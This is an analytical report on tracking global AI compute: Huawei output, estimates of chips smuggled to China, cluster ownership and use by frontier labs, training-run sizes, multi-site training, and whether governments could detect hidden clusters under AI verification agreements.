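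Memory may limit Huawei more than yield does. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new US controls cut off the supply. At an assumed eight stacks per chip, that would be enough for nearly 900,000 chips, so stockpiles could keep production going for some time. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

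These uncertainties matter a lot for estimates of China's capacity but little for the world total. Nvidia supplies about two thirds of the world's new AI compute, so 4% of its output is less than 3% of that total. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as analysts think, the remainder would hardly change.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world total. Smuggling shifts these chips from "Other" to China without changing the total, because Nvidia had already counted them as sales to buyers elsewhere.

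Epoch AI made two estimates of chip smuggling, one from the chips that left legitimate supply chains and one from the market for them inside China. For the first, it added up the chips in cases from indictments and news reports, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. If 80% of the alleged volume were real and investigators had found a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be about 900,000. Further discounts for individual cases brought the median down to 530,000.

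The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25% draws on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. The lowest rate gives a total eight times as large as the highest does.

The market estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, the ranges were 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. The geometric means of the endpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips, which gives a total of nearly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total to around 145,000. The 2025 estimate includes more capable chips and a wider range of sellers, and the median for both years together was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

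Two cases make up almost 90% of the documented volume:

| Case | Alleged volume (H100-equivalents) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 141,000 | US indictment over $2.5 billion of servers |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | about 111,000 | Press investigation |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | Allegation |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea deal |

The Supermicro indictment alleges that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the front company ordered at the defendants' direction were diverted there. No court has tested these claims yet. The Megaspeed figure is less certain. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 or so could be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. C4ADS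 (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, found that Megaspeed's ownership was opaque and that its ultimate owners might have ties to China.

Earlier estimates are similar, but they aren't independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) published a model by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist with a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI based its market estimate on that model. ChinaTalk also started from it and estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined.

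Customs records offer a more independent check. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. At the value per chip in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Errors in the records could explain part of the gap, but it is large enough to suggest substantial smuggling through Malaysia alone.

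With smuggled chips included, China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The official total for March 2026 is equivalent to about the same number of H100s at 16-bit precision. The match may be partly luck, since the two totals don't cover exactly the same chips or dates, but it is further evidence against the "dark compute" claim. Epoch AI separately estimates from customs and production data that about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 is in China, which is also consistent with these totals. None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

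### Wafers, packaging and memory

Analysts can also look further up the supply chain, where they have even fewer companies to watch. TSMC makes the processors, then mounts them beside their memory on a thin layer of silicon, a process called CoWoS packaging. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

Packaging and memory are more useful than wafers for counting AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced wafers. Phones, PCs and other products used most of the remaining wafers. A large batch of unreported AI chips could therefore go unnoticed in wafer production, but it would be much easier to spot in the output of TSMC's packaging lines.

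Epoch AI estimates the packaging supply from reports of TSMC's monthly capacity, which rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later. Allowing for about eight weeks between packaging and shipment, it estimates that 580,000–625,000 wafers were available for the chips shipped in 2025. To find how much of this the four companies used, it converts their estimated chip sales into wafers, using the size of each chip and the share that survive packaging.

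The result isn't an independent count, because the chip numbers come from the same sales estimates. It can still expose some mistakes, since four companies can't use more than 100% of the supply. If they used 90% and TSMC's capacity is no higher than reported, their true sales can be at most about 11% higher than Epoch AI estimates. Other designers could have made at most a ninth as many chips of similar size on TSMC's lines as those four companies did.

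Chips made and packaged in China fall outside this limit. For other chips, supplier data can give some advance notice, because TSMC makes the processors about sixteen weeks before the finished chips ship. Outsiders who saw a sudden rise in production would know about new capacity a few months before it reached a data centre, but they would still have to find out who had ordered it.

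## If every cluster were known, would the training runs be known too?

A complete list of clusters would put an upper bound on the size of a training run, but it wouldn't show which runs took place. Developers rent many of their chips, use most of their computing power for experiments and serving customers, and can spread one run over several sites. OpenAI's final training runs probably used about 5% of its capacity in 2025, so even an exact count of its chips wouldn't be enough to work out the size of its models.

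### Who uses the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies with enormous fleets, but they share these with advertising systems and, at Google, with cloud customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
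|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and images of Colossus |

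OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. It rented mostly Nvidia chips, so Epoch AI assumes that its mix of chips followed Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A chip in a GB200 rack needs 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast. With about three chips of the H100's generation for every two of the newer one, a megawatt supplies 945 H100-equivalents:

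**1,900 megawatts × 945 = 1.8 million H100-equivalents**

Epoch AI's full model, which includes some older and slower A100s, gives 1.74 million. Much of the uncertainty comes from the chip mix and from what OpenAI meant by 1.9 gigawatts. The model assumes a 10% chance that the figure includes cooling and other overheads, which would leave less power for chips. As a separate check, OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 implies 1.64 million at the rental prices of the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when the estimate is 384,000 based on power and 506,000 based on spending.

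The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. It comes from a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, 74% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could be right if much of Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if the Amazon and Google chips it rents are cheaper than Nvidia's.

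The estimate of DeepMind's computing power depends less on how many chips Google has than on how Google divides them. Epoch AI estimates that Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation. Google has said that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run its Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the rest, or 46% overall. DeepMind would have about 1 million H100-equivalents if those shares were 20% and 40%, and 2.4 million if they were 60% and 80%. That range covers nearly all of the 90% interval for DeepMind, so a perfect count of Google's chips would barely narrow the interval. The estimate for Meta has the same problem, and Epoch AI calls its guess at the lab's share "vibe-sy".

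SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because nearly all its chips were at two well-studied sites that it didn't yet share. (The documentation now gives it a slightly higher median, 635,000.)

The five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, two fifths of the roughly 15.5 million then in operation. OpenAI alone used 10–15%, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*. A newly discovered cluster is therefore more likely than not to belong to someone who isn't training a frontier model.

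A data center can also change tenants. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October for $920 million a month, even though Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company.

The prices give a rough idea of how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic got. The chips Google rents are probably equivalent to 280,000 H100s, so it pays about $4.50 an hour per H100-equivalent. At that rate, Anthropic's payments would rent about 380,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 has about 280,000, which leaves about 100,000 for Colossus 2. But Anthropic may pay a different rate, since prices vary a lot with contract length. The company told investors that short-term computing commitments cost "significantly more" than multi-year deals, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped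 in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

That estimate is possible only because SpaceX names the deal in its prospectus. Anthropic's larger arrangements with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of much bigger totals, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter from the advisory firm capefearadvisors. It may become easier to track which clusters Anthropic uses if the company moves to its own sites. It has committed about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and Nolan reports that much of this relates to its own dedicated infrastructure.

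### What the chips are doing

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and development (R&D) and serving users. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget that year on research and training. But R&D covers far more than the final training run, the one that produces the released model.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024, and only about 10% of it went to final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest paid for small-scale experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Denain and Wu found similar shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai (12%) and MiniMax (23%), which had published their accounts before going public.

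They worked out the cost of each final run by converting its training compute into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3. The MiniMax result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. All three percentages are shares of spending rather than of operations. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of operations is probably higher.

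If final runs also took a tenth of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2025, they used about 5% of its total capacity. Assuming steady growth, the company's fleet averaged roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents over the year, or about 330 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 5% of that (16 million chip-days) would be enough for 5.7×10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4 took. But the fleet would look the same if the share were 2% or 20%, which would make the total 2.3×10²⁶ or 2.3×10²⁷ FLOP.

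More chips don't necessarily mean larger training runs, either. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used less computing than the one for GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Over the same year, OpenAI's R&D computing budget was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion, and its computing capacity more than quadrupled. Scaling up from GPT-4.5 in line with the number of chips would have wrongly predicted a larger run for GPT-5.

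Reinforcement learning makes the categories harder to separate. In this stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same kind of computing as answering customers. Reinforcement learning also uses chips less efficiently than pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for pretraining and much less for reinforcement learning. Two developers could therefore keep the same number of chips busy for the same number of days and do very different amounts of training.

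### Runs that span several sites

Google trained its first Gemini model across several sites. *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes, describes how Google arranged its TPUs in groups of 4,096, each holding a full copy of the model, and linked the groups within and between data centres. OpenAI has confirmed that it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5. Google later split Gemini 2.5 across neighbouring buildings, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

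These companies used data parallelism, in which every site has a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of training data. The sites then exchange the changes they have calculated, average them, and apply the average to every copy before starting the next batch. The exchange takes a lot of bandwidth because the changes are as large as the model itself.

Epoch AI worked through the example of a training run far larger than any known today, using 5×10²⁸ FLOP and 10 gigawatts of chips spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model would have 72 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, an update to all of them would be about 1,150 terabits. A network carrying 6,000 terabits a second would send that in 0.19 seconds, plus 0.024 seconds for the signal to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Each batch would take about 4.8 seconds to process, so exchanging updates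 would add less than 5% to the training time, or less than five days to a 100-day run.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a distributed run has more points of failure and needs permits in many places. The calculation assumes engineers can coordinate the chips within each site as well as they do today.

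Today's models need much less. Microsoft says its AI network supports up to 400 terabits a second. If all of that capacity were available between two sites, sending the changes for a model with 2 trillion parameters would take 0.08 seconds. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Transformer that Microsoft has signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

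Other methods reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends only the overall change in that copy. A newer version from Google also lets sites work at different speeds without waiting for one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on a 5-billion-parameter model in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). The new method averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also worked with a mix of two TPU types, one slower than the other. In another test, Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

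The links may not need to be very reliable. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated a long fibre connection and found that 5 bits per value were enough instead of 16, even when the link was down for 2% of the exchanges. But Reddy measured this on a network with only 22,000 parameters.

None of these experiments comes near frontier scale. By the usual formula, training the 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 3×10²² FLOP. Grok 4 took roughly 17,000 times as much. Douillard and colleagues report that their method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but their evidence only goes up to 9 billion parameters. Fast dedicated fibre is better proven for frontier models.

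Cluster databases are commonly used to estimate the largest possible training run from the largest site, but that estimate can be too low if developers train across several sites. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* described Colossus as probably the only single site large enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Yet a sixth of the chips OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could do that run in about 100 days at 40% utilisation, and they wouldn't all need to be at one site if OpenAI could link enough of them. A safer limit is the combined capacity of all the chips a developer uses that have fast enough connections, but outsiders rarely know which sites are connected.

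The opposite mistake is to treat a campus as one machine when several tenants use its chips. Epoch AI's database lists Colossus 2 as a single entry, but SpaceXAI shares it with Anthropic and perhaps others.

Satellites could still find the sites in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt distributed training scenario, because each would have 300 to 800 megawatts. For very large runs, it is therefore easy to overstate some people's worry, reported by Transformer, that distributed training will make it much harder for governments to track who can train frontier models. The connection between the sites would be harder to find, especially if a company rented existing cables. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the United States has vast amounts of unused "dark fibre", which a company could use without digging new trenches that would show up in satellite images.

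### Working back from the model

Estimating a training run's compute from the model's size and training data doesn't require knowing who used which building. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the estimate. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth had 2 trillion parameters, 288 billion of them active, and was trained on just over 30 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by the active parameters and the tokens gives about 5.2×10²⁵ FLOP.

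Meta also disclosed that it used 32,000 H100s for Behemoth, so we can compare the two kinds of estimate for this model. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, those chips would have needed about 47 days, which is plausible. But Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for frontier models. An analyst who knew only about that cluster and assumed a 90-day run on all of it would have estimated 3.1×10²⁶ FLOP, which is six times too high.

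Developers now seldom publish this much, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each test, it fits a curve relating compute to scores, using models whose training compute is known, and then finds the compute that matches the new model's score. Combining many tests makes the estimate steadier.

Benchmark scores are a poor guide to training compute when developers differ in efficiency. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. A developer can also train on the output of someone else's model. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose, according to Denain and Wu. In both cases, a curve based on less efficient models would overestimate training compute. Epoch AI tries to limit the problem by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency,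 but that requires judging the efficiency of a developer that has disclosed little.

Epoch AI labels its training compute estimates "confident" (within a factor of 3), "likely" (within a factor of 10) or "speculative" (within a factor of 31). If a speculative estimate is 10²⁶ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and the length of the run.

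When the model estimate is this loose, knowing the cluster can help. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Suppose that Epoch AI's estimate of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is right to within a factor of 3, which gives a range of 1.7×10²⁶ to 1.5×10²⁷. Colossus 1 started with 100,000 chips in September 2024 and had about 200,000 by February 2025. Over the ten months before the release, it could supply roughly 45 million chip-days. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, that is enough for 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP:

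| Training compute of Grok 4 (FLOP) | Share of Colossus 1's output over ten months |
|---|---|
| 1.7×10²⁶ | 11% |
| 5×10²⁶ | 32% |
| 10²⁷ | 64% |
| 1.5×10²⁷ | 96% |

The top of the range is very unlikely, because a run that large would have left almost no computing power for experiments or customers. If Grok 4 was the model in question, the cluster's capacity also casts doubt on the suggestion, which Transformer calls dubious, that xAI had completed a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Such a run was possible, but it would have taken nearly two thirds of the site's output. Judging by the cluster alone, Grok 4's training run could have been any size up to 1.6×10²⁷ FLOP, but the model estimate rules out a very small one.

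This comparison has two weak points. The limit would be higher if xAI trained partly at 8 bits or used many rented chips. The two estimates also need to be independent, but analysts often guess a secretive developer's training compute from the size of its cluster, and comparing that guess with the same cluster proves nothing.

The list of known runs is falling behind the list of known machines. Grok 4 is still the largest run in Epoch AI's data, though by mid-2026 Colossus 2 had about four times the capacity of Colossus 1. Epoch AI projected from past trends that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but that projection covers only publicly announced models whose training compute outsiders can estimate. Meta never released Behemoth, and its details are public only because Meta described it anyway. If a developer abandoned a run of that size and said nothing,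 outsiders would have no parameter count or benchmark score to work from, and the cluster would look much the same as if it had been serving customers.

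## Could a frontier-scale cluster be kept secret on purpose?

A government could probably keep a frontier-scale cluster secret from the public, but it would struggle to hide several hundred thousand chips from a rival's intelligence agencies. Researchers who study how to verify AI agreements think outsiders could find most clusters above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tried to hide them. If a state did try, the researchers can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are more judgement than measurement, since the researchers have no known secret frontier cluster to test them against.

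Whether a cluster could be kept secret depends largely on who is hiding it and from whom. A company hiding one from its own government has to deal with utilities, tax offices and inspectors who can demand records. A government hiding one from another government controls those records, so its rival has to rely on satellites, the chip trade and human sources.

The answer also depends on what counts as frontier scale. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about five months, but 40,000 would need a year and 10,000 would need four years.

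### The traces a large cluster leaves

Power use is the hardest trace to hide. Epoch AI puts Google's Omaha site, with 199,000 H100-equivalents, at 237 megawatts of IT power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) compare the power use of a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips to that of a small city. They point out that such a site needs large transmission lines, which are visible even in public satellite images. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and they have drafted a treaty to do it.

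A row of cooling towers beside a small building is also a good reason to look more closely. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need an array of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

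Chip sales leave records. Scher and colleagues expect that even a classified government programme would have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to named owners. They think investigators could also trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

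That limit applies only to owners nobody knows about. A government or company could openly buy a million chips and put some of them in a secret building, and the sales records would still account for all of them. The figure also dates from the end of 2025, and the world total has probably doubled since then.

Finally, many people have to know about a large cluster. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, counted 287 contributors credited by OpenAI for GPT-4, 529 by Meta for Llama 3 and 1,254 by Google for Gemini. These lists mostly leave out the people who build and maintain data centres and supply their parts, so thousands of people could know something about it.

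If each of GPT-4's 287 contributors independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing a secret project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 76%. But a state can choose people for their discretion and watch them closely, so the real chance could be much lower. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

### Why the traces may not be enough

Much of the argument that secrecy is possible comes from the same researchers. Many industrial sites use as much power as a large cluster. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) counts about fifty American industrial sites with an average load of at least 150 megawatts, including refineries, steel mills, metal smelters and chip factories. Koopmanschap and Barten add 137 American cryptocurrency mines, some as large as 500 megawatts. High electricity use is therefore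 a reason to investigate a site, but not proof that it is a data centre.

Fifty sites is a short list for a domestic inspector, though. Parshall calculates that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP spread over two years would take about 20,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision. They would draw around 32 megawatts, including cooling. An inspector looking for that much extra load at an existing plant could visit every plausible candidate in the country.

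Smaller sites, especially those below 100 megawatts, attract less attention. Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centres will be "so obscure" that no news, rumours or databases mention them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Yet a 100-megawatt site could hold nearly 70,000 H100s, enough to match the compute of the Grok 4 training run in about seven months.

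China's chip supply is hard to track. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million processors for Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to shell companies after US export controls took effect. If all of them ended up in working chips, their combined 16-bit speed would equal that of about 760,000 H100s. TSMC is the most closely watched chip manufacturer in the world, yet the diversion was discovered only after the processors had been made, when specialists took apart a Huawei chip. China also obtains chips through smuggling.

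These examples show that a country can acquire a very large number of chips without other governments noticing at the time, but not that it can install and power them all in one place unseen.

States have hidden large programmes before, and the best-documented cases are nuclear. Wasil and colleagues warn in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that remote monitoring has limited ability to detect concerted attempts at concealment.

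### The layers of evidence researchers would combine

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, an early technical plan for checking compliance with rules on large training runs. As Koopmanschap and Barten describe it, the plan would track each chip from the factory to a registered site and let inspectors check what it had been used for. If the tracking worked, inspectors would only need to search for chips sold before it began.

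Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation RAND, split the problem into two tasks. Inspectors must check what declared data centres are doing, and they must also check that no large undeclared clusters exist. The paper describes six layers of evidence that could each help with both:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that monitor the network between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use
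- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three rely on technology that mostly still needs to be developed and tested. The last three could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues warn that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest task, because a state that wants to cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Excellent monitoring of declared data centres would therefore do little good if inspectors couldn't find undeclared ones.

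*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a power meter could, within a day, catch most training runs disguised as inference. But somebody has to install the meter, so the method works only at sites inspectors already know about and can't find hidden ones.

Satellite images, open sources and visits to suspicious sites aren't among the six layers. Baker and colleagues call them supplementary because they expect a determined state to get around them. Scher and colleagues rate the same methods much more highly. This table gives their ratings for one country checking another:

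| Evidence | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not rated useful |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Very useful | Not rated useful | Not rated useful |
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
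| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |

The two groups disagree partly because they assume different conditions. Under MIRI's treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would require owners to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Governments would have collected intelligence beforehand, and inspectors could enter any site with unusual power use, including every aluminium smelter. Satellite images would then only need to show inspectors where to go. Baker and colleagues apply a much harder test by asking whether each method would work by itself against a state determined to defeat it.

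Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. They are probably right, but verification would then depend on politics. At present no agreement gives American inspectors the right to enter a Chinese data centre, or Chinese inspectors the right to enter an American one.

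### How small a cluster could inspectors find?

The limit of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, rests on thin evidence. It comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

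None of those data centres was disguised, and recognising one in an image is easier than searching a whole country for it. Epoch AI's experience suggests that a public search misses many sites well above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Their range for deliberate concealment, 10,000 to 100,000, is even less certain.

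MIRI's plan has a more ambitious timetable. Authorities would find and start monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The remaining clusters above 16 would take up to two years. Scher and colleagues present this as a schedule for a cooperative programme, so it is little help in estimating how long a search would take if a major government resisted.

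Parshall gives the most detailed numbers, for a government searching its own territory. If a training run is spread over many small sites, inspectors need to find only one of them to expose it:

**chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − share of candidates inspected)^(number of hidden sites)**

Parshall considers a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over 131 sites, among 235,000 locations that could plausibly house one. If inspectors visited 5,300 of those locations (2.3%) at random over two years, they would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131 sites.

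Larger runs are easier to detect because they need more sites. In a less favourable scenario, inspectors would need to carry out about 40,000 inspections a year to have a 95% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, 6,700 for 10²⁶ and 800 for 10²⁷. For comparison, the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, carries out around 30,000 a year.

These estimates assume that an inspector who visits the right site always recognises the cluster, and that the government can trust its own electricity data. The second assumption is reasonable for a government looking for a private company's cluster, but it fails if the government itself is hiding the cluster from another country.

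Utilities have found hidden loads before. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they did this at about 4,000 sites. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Each site used roughly as much power as 16 H100s with their cooling, so the method can find very small loads, although here it succeeded only after the problem had become very large.

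### What nuclear monitoring caught and missed

Nuclear inspectors have been much better at watching declared sites than at finding secret ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that in about fifty years, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the full safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). But Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and the IAEA's inspections didn't reveal them. Israel bombed a building in Syria several years before the agency concluded that it had "very likely" been a reactor.

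Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon, which led governments to strengthen the inspection system. Since the late 1990s, many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice. Baker knows of no major failure under these stronger rules, but they have hardly been tested. The one known test case is Iran, where inspectors took samples at three suspicious sites and found traces of processed uranium at all of them.

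Governments tipped off the IAEA about at least some of those sites. The agency has no spies, and it often learns of violations from national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect AI verification to work similarly, with weaker states relying on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. But other countries can't easily check a claim based on secret sources.

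*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that human sources will become more important as AI fills technical intelligence with noise and disinformation. If so, people who know about a cluster may eventually provide better evidence of it than satellite images do.

Researchers without access to secrets have also made important nuclear discoveries. In 2021, Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists used a short clip from Chinese state television to find a missile training area where inflatable domes covered new silos. The domes were partly meant to hide the silos from satellites, but they were so distinctive that other researchers used them to find three more silo fields within a month. Korda, who found one of the three fields, reports in *Eyes in the Sky* (2026) that together they had room for 320 silos.

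Korda also describes how Kristensen and a colleague estimated the US stockpile at 5,100 warheads in 2010, just before the government announced it had 5,113. These results are impressive, but successes are easier to count than failures. Baker makes the same point about the whole nuclear record, since outsiders wouldn't know about a programme that stayed secret.

The nuclear comparison has limits. Nuclear material gives off radiation, which inspectors can measure and compare with an agreed standard. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable measurement can tell inspectors whether an AI system will be harmful. A hidden cluster gives off only heat, as a factory does, and leaves no residue to sample once the chips are removed. An undeclared data centre is also less suspicious than an undeclared nuclear plant, because it may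 belong to a company that values its privacy.

AI also leaves less time. Parshall uses an Epoch AI formula for the longest training run worth starting, which reflects how quickly hardware, algorithms and budgets improve:

**longest worthwhile run = 1 ÷ (combined yearly growth rate)**

At today's growth rates, a training run is worth continuing for at most about four and a half months, because a longer one would fall behind a run that started later with better chips and methods. Under a treaty that slowed progress, that limit would rise to about two years. A monitoring system that took several years to confirm a secret reactor could still prevent a bomb, but at that speed it would find a frontier training run long after it had finished.

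### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can together make detection likely, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose satellites, electricity data, chip sales and human sources each have a 50% chance of revealing a cluster. If they are independent, the chance that all four miss it is 0.5⁴, or about 6%, so the chance that at least one reveals it is about 94%.

If the four always succeed or fail together, the combined chance is only 50%. In an intermediate case, where each still has a 50% chance overall but there is a 30% chance that something defeats all four at once, the combined chance is about 70%.

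In practice, the signals that could reveal a secret cluster are partly correlated. Koopmanschap and Barten show that satellite images and electricity data both become less useful as sites get smaller, so a site that escapes one is more likely to escape the other. Human sources depend less on a site's size, which is a good reason to include them even if they are unreliable.

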